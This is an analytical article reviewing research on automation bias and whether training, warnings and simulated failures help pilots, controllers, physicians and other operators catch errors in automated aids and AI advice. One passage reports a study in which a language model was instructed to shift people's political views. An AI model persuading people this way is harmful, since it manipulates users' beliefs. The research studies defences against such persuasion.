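By their own standard, the pilots should have looked for confirmation of the warning, even though a real fire leaves little time and fire warnings are usually right. They knew the procedure and where to find confirmation.

Mosier and colleagues also report that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. They may have filled in what a real fire would have looked like. This makes it hard to tell whether they had skipped the other indicators or misread them, and operators who are asked after an incident whether they checked will not always answer reliably.

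The experimenters had also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This came from an analysis after the fact, so it could just mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible. Managers may not get the same benefit by telling operators that they will have to answer for their decisions.

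Ready-made answers can mislead people even in flight planning, where they have more time to think. In Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), airline pilots chose new routes around bad weather using software that offered different amounts of help. Pilots who received a recommended route were more likely to accept a poor one than pilots who had to sketch their own. Those who accepted poor routes seem to have seen the relevant evidence but not weighed it properly, since evaluating the route was their whole task. A suggestion that arrives before a pilot has thought about the problem may shape what the pilot then considers.

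Attention can also fail without any misplaced trust. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport security screeners and analyzed data from 99 of them. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, and a simulated detection system drew a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In some bags, the frame marked a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere.

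The screeners missed more knives when the system made this kind of error. They may have judged correctly that the framed object was no bomb and then stopped searching too early. The system looked only for explosives, so it gave no advice about knives that they could have trusted. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of such errors and lead organisations to respond with training that does not address all of them. For the screeners, Huegli and colleagues suggest clear instructions or sending every flagged bag straight to a second inspection, so that the first screener no longer has to decide whether the alarm is true.

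### What experience, a second person and instruction change

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias occurs in both naive and expert participants, affects teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The underlying experiments do not rule out differences in how strong the bias is.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of experience directly. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images, with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. There was no AI, because the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

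| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggestion that placed a finding in too high a category. Such errors would lead to unnecessary follow-up more often than to a missed cancer.

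Part of this may have been reasonable deference. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, someone who had started with no opinion about the AI's accuracy could reasonably have put it at about 92%. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings than the others, so they had more reason to prefer the AI's. The percentages do not show how often each group would have been right unaided, so we cannot tell how much of the drop the suggestions caused. The experiment does show that even specialists can follow many wrong suggestions after a short run of correct ones.

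Sánchez is cautious about the medical evidence, and says the case that relying on AI harms performance rests on single studies or studies with limited designs. One of these suggests that skill may fade once a tool does the work. Doctors who had routinely used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, found them in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed in the meantime. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, it differs from automation bias, because the doctor would be searching properly and still miss the growth.

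Experience does not always protect pilots either. Research has found that more experienced pilots are more prone to omission errors. This fits the attentional model, since they have had more time to learn that checking rarely turns up a problem.

In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students working in pairs were no better at catching the aid's errors than students working alone. The study tested 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, on a version of the same flight task. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

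Skitka suggests that people may put in less effort when they share a task. But with 48 crews of each kind and widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error in six. Student pairs also lack the assigned roles and spoken cross-checks of an airline crew. A parallel simulator experiment at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it didn't test pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether a second pilot helps.

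The same experiment with students compared ways of instructing participants. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third group was told to verify and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the screen also showed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Neither the on-screen reminder nor telling people that they must verify made a significant difference, but learning about the errors did. Students who learned about them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those who had heard only that they could verify. That is about a third fewer, although they still followed 43% of them. They missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction appears at a particular moment and can remind the person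 to check it, while a missing alert gives no such cue. To notice the event without an alert, the person would have to keep scanning the gauges, which is the work the aid was meant to save.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published this result in 2000, ten years before Parasuraman and Manzey's review. It is compatible with the review's claim if "prevented" means eliminated, but it does not support the broader reading that instruction is useless, at least against commission errors. It is unclear whether the benefit would last, since the students began the flights soon after the lesson. There is also evidence that more general teaching is not enough for professionals. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice.

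## Teaching operators how the tool works

A lesson about a conflict alert can change what controllers believe about the alert and how they check it. This can improve joint performance, meaning how often the controller and the alert together reach the right decision. The lesson does not change the alert itself, so an alert that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless aircraft pairs before the lesson will still wrongly flag 2% afterward.

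Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and an operator always follows it. After a good course, she catches 40 of its 100 errors and still accepts all of its correct advice, so she is right 940 times. She will keep missing the other 60 errors until someone improves the tool or gives her better information to check it against. After a course that only makes her suspicious, she might catch the same 40 errors but also overrule the tool in 45 cases where it is right. She would then be right 895 times, five fewer than before the course.

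Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a partial exception because the wording of a question affects the answer. A doctor who learns to describe a case more fully may get better advice, but the model will still make errors even when the question is clear.

### Five links from a lesson to a better decision

The case for teaching operators about a tool rests on five links:

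1. Teaching changes what operators believe about the tool.
2. Their new beliefs change how much they trust it.
3. Their new level of trust changes how they rely on it.
4. Their reliance becomes selective, so that they follow good advice and reject bad advice case by case.
5. The change lasts under workload, when other tasks compete for their attention.

If each of the five links held for 80% of the trainees who had got that far, only about a third of a class would end up making better decisions on a busy shift (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, and the links are probably not independent. Still, trainees can do well on a knowledge test on the last afternoon, the measure trainers collect most easily, even if the course achieves little at work.

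The links don't all have to operate in order. A lesson might lead people to check a tool more often without changing how much they say they trust it, and some of the evidence below seems to fit this pattern.

### Beliefs and trust

AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for teaching it. Many users don't know how a language model's answers can be flawed. For instance, its explanations can be inconsistent or fail to reflect how it reached an answer. Published test scores don't help much either, because few people know what 85% on a standard benchmark implies for their own question.

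People can learn this material. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, the 141 people who did the exercise scored 55.22 on an AI literacy questionnaire, against 51.44 for the 133 people in a control group. The gap of just under 0.6 standard deviations is respectable for a single session, but participants rated their own literacy.

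Despite the extra literacy, trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among those who did the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The control activity also discussed the limitations of AI, which may explain why trust fell in both. If so, a short account of the limitations lowered trust about as much as the more elaborate exercise did.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, looked at whether such information brings trust closer to what a tool can do. Their 418 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's verdict. Every verdict came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the verdict. Participants rated their trust in each verdict and estimated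 how accurate it was, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three showed the AI being confident, unconfident, or both. The fifth also covered a limitation, showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the AI's verdict a great deal.

Disclosing the limitation had small and inconsistent effects. Ventura and colleagues measured how closely participants' case-by-case trust matched each of six indicators of the AI's performance. The limitation group and the group without examples differed on three of the six. The groups also differed on a general trust questionnaire, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' prior attitudes and knowledge. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst made no difference,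 and trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

The particular set of 15 images each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, and the introduction added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that experience with the tool matters more than information given in advance. That may be true, but part of the result could arise without any learning. Participants' average trust was about 70 out of 100, and someone who rates everything near 70 will look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it did much better or worse.

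Teaching can also move trust in the wrong direction. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation gave students a reason to excuse the errors, so they trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it. Explaining a tool's weaknesses in training may therefore increase trainees' trust in it.

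### Telling people that the tool makes errors

A warning is the shortest form of training. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about omission and commission errors, but telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help significantly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments on warnings about the AI itself.

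Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether most cells were dark or light. They practised with feedback first. An AI then advised them on 60 images and was wrong on 10 of them, always those with 60% of cells in one colour and 40% in the other. After that they classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the images with that 60/40 mix.

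| Experiment | What participants heard | Errors while the AI gave wrong advice | Errors afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: 198 adults online | Nothing about errors | About 30% | About 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | About 17% | About 14% |
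| 3: 243 adults online | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, participants who heard that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer than half as many errors as those who heard nothing. They were no worse on the images where the AI was right, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The statistical support is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the only significant difference between any two groups was between these two, in the second half of the assisted phase.

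After the task, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. Those told nothing about its accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%, yet they followed wrong advice most often. Those told that 20% of its advice was wrong estimated 27.3%, and those told that 80% was correct estimated 35%. A more accurate belief about the AI's overall error rate did not keep participants from following wrong advice. The warning may instead have made people look at the cells before accepting the label above them.

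The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but the benefit during the assisted phase almost disappeared. Warned participants were wrong on 32% of the images where the AI was wrong, and unwarned participants on 35%; the difference was not significant. People without any AI were wrong on 4%. So the evidence needed to correct the AI was easy to see, and nearly everyone could use it without AI advice.

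Vicente and Matute still see some protection from the warning in the third experiment. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and the warned group did not. But that comparison is indirect, and the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The general warning worked in one of two experiments that used the same task and recruited participants from the same online platform. An organisation should not expect much from a similar notice on a login screen.

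Warnings can work without lowering trust, at least outside decision support. The preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that people can prompt such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), and their trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

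This suggests that a lesson can affect vigilance directly, without first changing trust. But Orchinik and Rand measured how far people's views moved, and political topics seldom have a correct answer to move towards. By that measure, someone who resists every claim, true or false, would count as a complete success, whereas a controller who did the same with conflict alerts would be dangerous.

### Physicians after 20 hours of training

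*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had received far more preparation than a warning, having completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups of 22. Everyone had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and planted errors in three of the six for the other. Participants could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

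Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The second group also chose the right final diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

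These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group with planted errors would have diagnosed about 62% of the other three correctly. That would be a large drop from 90.5%, but it would also mean that the wrong advice often didn't mislead them, perhaps because some of them never looked at it.

The 14-point gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. Physicians in the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, while the others had bad advice on three. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. The bad advice likely misled physicians to some degree, but the gap probably overstates how much.

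The trial had no untrained group either. Physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when the advice was wrong, but the trial can't show whether the training had reduced the problem. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, and did nothing if they would have lost 14. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI literacy training fails.

Testing the training would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. The effect of training would be the difference between the trained and untrained physicians' gaps in results between sound and flawed advice. With 22 physicians in each group, this design would need twice as many participants as the trial and would still give a less precise estimate than the trial's single gap, because the uncertainty in both gaps adds up. This may be one reason why nobody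 seems to have run such a trial with physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of 60 physicians, all of whom had also had AI training. Another trial, in 2026, tested visual cues beside the advice, also with trained physicians.

### Why knowing how a model works doesn't show which answer is wrong

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from patterns in its training data. It uses the same process whether it names the right disease or the wrong one, and its sentences can be equally fluent in both cases. A physician who understands this knows that any answer might be wrong, but this knowledge gives her no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

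Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

*Odds that this answer is wrong = usual odds of a wrong answer × how many times more common this warning sign is among wrong answers than among right ones*

General AI literacy can give operators a better idea of how often such tools fail. To trust some answers more than others, they also need a warning sign that appears more often when the tool is wrong.

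Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. To an operator who knows only the error rate, every answer is 10% likely to be wrong, so she can only check all of them, none of them or a random sample. If she checks 150 at random, she can expect to find 15 of the errors.

Now suppose she also knows a warning sign, such as a symptom that the tool tends to misread, and that this sign is present in 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. An answer with the sign has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 out of 150), compared with about 5% for an answer without it (40 out of 850). She can now find up to 60 errors by checking the same number of answers.

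Operators who know how a particular tool works can recognize signs that it may be wrong. For example, a controller may know that a conflict alert is calculated on the assumption that climbing aircraft will keep climbing. The limitation that Ventura and colleagues disclosed, that the AI is sensitive to small changes in an image, is less useful because people can't tell from it whether the AI has misjudged the image on the screen. The reliability score beside each verdict would have been a better guide, if it was accurate.

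Operators' own expertise is the other main way to catch a tool's errors. A physician who knows the medicine and reads the blood results carefully may notice that the suggested disease doesn't fit them. AI literacy can give her a reason to check, but she still needs the medical knowledge to do it. Only this kind of check could have worked in the Pakistani trial, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A course on how ChatGPT typically fails would have been of little use there. ChatGPT's own errors may follow patterns that physicians could learn, so training might work better in practice than it could in this trial.

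A course for controllers would therefore be more useful if it spent less time on how neural networks learn and more on the situations in which this tool goes wrong. But the instructor has to know those situations, and the developer may not have found them yet. Trainees may also need practice with the tool's failures before they can recognise them quickly.

### Cadets and the general public

The comparison most favourable to training comes from the US military. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university. The academy teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and also about warfighting and decisions with serious consequences.

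Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which the experimenters had made right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the five easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

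Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex and several other differences. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that training may reduce one error without reducing the other. The trial counts make that conclusion hard to accept. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But its total for cadets is 516, close to the 524 or so easier trials in which the design would give cadets any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions).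 About half of the 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the paper classes 229 of those as rejections, which is 89%.

Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so most would already have had the right answer before they saw correct advice. The count of rejections therefore probably includes many cadets who kept their answer because they agreed with the AI. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out cases in which the first answer and the advice match.

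It is even harder to tell whether training explains the difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice. The cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made this kind of AI familiar, and the cadets took it in 2025. Cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A single adjustment for practice scores may not remove the effect of the cadets' advantage.

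The paper's statistics are also evidence against AI knowledge as the explanation. Cadets scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25). But once the model accounted for being a cadet, people with higher scores on the index were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets' general trust in AI was almost the same as the public's, at 0.61 and 0.59. Military training, selection for the academy or skill at recognising aircraft could each explain the result just as well as lessons about AI could. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the AI training was responsible.

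Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%), which looks like the selective reliance a course should produce. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions (11.7% against 11.4%). Paying attention to a tool's testing history is sensible in general, but it could not improve accuracy here because the recommendations were right or wrong at random whatever the description.

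A little knowledge may even do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, run by two of them with 9,000 adults, in which automation bias followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern. The pattern is named after the finding that beginners who have learned a little tend to overestimate how much they understand. If the same holds for operators, a one-hour introduction could make some of them more willing to follow wrong advice.

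### Whether the change lasts under workload

None of these experiments tested whether the training works during a long, busy shift. Vicente and Matute's participants finished within about a quarter of an hour. The Pakistani physicians had more than twelve minutes per case and no other patients waiting. The West Point cadets had only seconds to look at each aircraft, which is closer to control-room conditions, but they had no second task.

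The decline in checking that Parasuraman and Manzey describe is a reason to expect lessons to fade. A controller who returns from a course determined to check every alert will find nearly all of them correct, which undercuts what the instructor said.

Trainers could measure this directly by recording how often operators open the underlying data before accepting a recommendation, both in the week after the course and six months later, and comparing busy shifts with quiet ones. Refreshers might slow the decline, though the studies above don't show how often operators would need them.

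### What law and guidance require

In July 2026, lawmakers weakened the European Union AI Act's general duty to teach people about AI. Article 4 originally required providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them, to ensure as far as they could that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July they must instead take measures to support the development of AI literacy, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026). Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed moving the duty from organisations to itself and the member states.

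The new Article 4 doesn't require any particular result. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) interprets it to mean that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify that individuals are competent. So a hospital could comply by running a course that improves nobody's decisions. Lawmakers have some excuse, because there is little evidence about which courses work, but attendance records don't show whether staff can recognise wrong advice.

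The Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

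The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Until then, the weaker Article 4 is the Act's main rule on training operators.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message already knew they should look for other signs of a fire. Article 14's design requirements are more promising, because operators can interpret and override a system only if it shows what its advice is based on.

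The Act applies to aviation mostly through aviation law. It requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when writing aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07), but these do not yet oblige anyone to train controllers or pilots in a particular way. Airlines and air traffic control providers that use AI do have the general duty under Article 4, like any other deployer.

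## Letting trainees experience the tool's failures

An instructor can tell controllers that a conflict alert sometimes fails to sound when two aircraft are converging, or can put them in a simulator where the alert fails and see who notices. The simulator takes more time and money, but people who have seen a wrong output in training tend to check more afterwards than people who have only been told about them.

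Operators rarely see a reliable tool fail during ordinary work. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Someone who used such a system for 1,500 hours a year over a 40-year career would have about a 0.6% chance of ever seeing it fail. AI tools that recommend actions will probably fail far more often, but a controller could still work for months before encountering a particular kind of failure, and that first encounter would be in live traffic.

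### A simulation that records every check

The main evidence comes from a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within set ranges automatically. Occasionally a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor broke, and participants had to find the cause and order the right repair.

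An automated aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault, then displays a diagnosis and a suggested repair. It can miss a fault, or detect one and get the cause wrong. A conflict tool that warns of conflicts and recommends turns could likewise miss a conflict, or detect one and recommend the wrong turn.

Operators can find the right answer without the aid. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values each stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and disappear again after ten seconds. Because the computer logs every click, the researchers could measure operators' checking directly instead of asking them how careful they had been.

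To measure how closely people watched the system while the aid was silent, they counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault. To measure how well people checked a diagnosis, they worked out in advance which readings would confirm it, then calculated the share of those readings that the operator opened before ordering the repair. A score of 0 meant the operator opened none of them, and a score of 1 meant the operator opened them all.

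Participants also had to write down a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model predicts that people will check an aid less when other tasks compete for their attention, as these did. In the experiments below that have published procedures, participants first spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand, so they could do the aid's job themselves. The experimenters also warned everyone that the aid could fail. These experiments therefore compared a warning alone with a warning followed by an actual failure.

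### Protection against one kind of failure

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran an experiment with 24 participants, in which some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training and others only heard that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of people still followed the aid when it was wrong.

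Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite failure in 2008. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed data from 23, because one had not followed the fault-finding procedure. All practised with the aid for three 20-minute runs containing ten faults. For one group the aid missed two of the ten, and for the other it correctly diagnosed all ten. Participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each run how well they had done, so the first group knew the aid had missed something.

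Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Measure | Met misses in practice | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18.2% | 80% |
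| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of the necessary readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small. The percentages for the first missed fault fit 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10, so one person changes a group's result by about ten percentage points. Still, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

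The gap between the groups had disappeared by the second missed fault, apparently because a single miss during the test taught the warned group what the others had learned in practice. Training is still useful even if operators learn this quickly, because in a control room the first failure could be a real conflict that nobody noticed. An exercise would let controllers experience that failure in a simulator instead.

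Neither group was protected against the false diagnosis. By the time it appeared, everyone had seen the aid miss two faults, and those who had met misses in practice had seen it miss four. About three-quarters of participants still followed it. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. How closely participants watched the system between alarms did not predict who would catch it.

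Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, and they have a point. People had learned that the alarm was unreliable without concluding that the rest of the aid was too, which is what Lee and See call functional specificity. If two parts of a tool work differently, a failure in one may be little evidence about the other. But this is still a problem for trainers, because the operators also had good reason to check the diagnoses, since the experimenters had told them to, and experiencing misses did not make them do it.

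The evidence is mixed on whether distrust of one function spreads to others. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray, in a 1996 experiment on process control, found that it did spread between separate functions of a system. The Berlin experiments did not reproduce this result, so instructors may not be able to rely on one function's failure to make trainees more careful about the others. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each function of a tool and the ways it can fail.

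They also found that people who overlooked a fault the tool had missed were no more likely than others to follow its false diagnosis, and concluded that the two errors are independent. With 23 people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate link. Even so, an instructor should not assume that a trainee who notices faults the tool misses will also reject its wrong recommendations.

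Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with another task. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and both lowered trust by similar amounts. But people acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and those using the aid prone to false alarms were more willing to do nothing when it gave no warning.

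Jackson and colleagues did not test training, but their result matters for designing failure exercises. An exercise full of false alerts might well teach controllers to dismiss real ones. Scores on a trust questionnaire afterwards could drop by the same amount whether trainees had learned to watch the traffic more closely or to dismiss alerts.

### One early failure, followed by up to two hours of work

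The missed-alarm experiment left open whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis would protect people against another one later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The aid now carried out the repair itself once the operator confirmed its diagnosis.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, and finally a wrong one. The other half had the same schedule without the early failure. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

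At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). This is the best evidence in the Berlin work that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors, but it is not very strong. If three students in the second group had made the error instead of two, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

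Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were about as likely to be misled as those who had seen 5 (5 of 44 against 6 of 44). If people check a tool less as they see it get more diagnoses right, the longer session should have produced more errors. Two hours may be too short for a decline in checking to show.

After the early failure, students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the two-hour session, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not met a failure. The experience seems to have changed behaviour without a lasting change in trust, so an instructor who used only the trust ratings would have wrongly thought that the lesson had worn off.

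The extra checking also seems not to have slowed decisions much, since the time between the alarm and the decision did not differ significantly between the groups. This is encouraging for settings where a check takes a few clicks, but less informative about a controller who has to call a colleague in the next sector to find out whether a recommended height is free.

### People who check and still get it wrong

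Operators can open all the necessary readings and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped at least one necessary reading, but 5 had opened them all. When asked, 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the 4 reported a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but their screens had shown a much lower flow. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 failed to recall all of the necessary readings.

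Manzey and colleagues describe the same 88 students again in their 2012 paper, so those results should not count as a second confirmation. They also report an experiment with 56 other students, of whom 42 had an aid and 14 did not. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, although the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

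In that experiment, 11 of the 18 misled students had opened every necessary reading. According to the logs, students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while students who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses. The students who missed it kept clicking through the readings but seem to have stopped thinking about them.

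Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which professional pilots also looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

Checking is an imperfect measure of good training. An operator could learn from an exercise that the instructor wants certain windows opened, and then open them without reading them. A log of clicks would still show a perfect score. Trainers therefore need to know what the operator understood from the display as well as whether the operator looked at it.

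### Does this refute the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias?

Besides its claim about training and instructions, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Manzey co-wrote that review and all the Berlin papers, so they are unlikely to flatly contradict each other.

The Berlin results support the review on instructions but only partly on training. All participants were told that the aid could fail. Among those who had not also experienced a failure, 80% overlooked the first fault it missed in one experiment, and 43% followed its first wrong diagnosis in another. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, experiencing a wrong diagnosis in training cut later commission errors by more than three-quarters, but 2 of 44 people still made one. Experiencing missed faults did not reduce commission errors.

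The point about simple practice is easier to reconcile, because practice with a tool that always works encourages operators to check less, and letting them see the tool fail during practice counteracts that decline. Manzey and colleagues cite the 2010 review when they suggest that training designers should take experience with failures into account.

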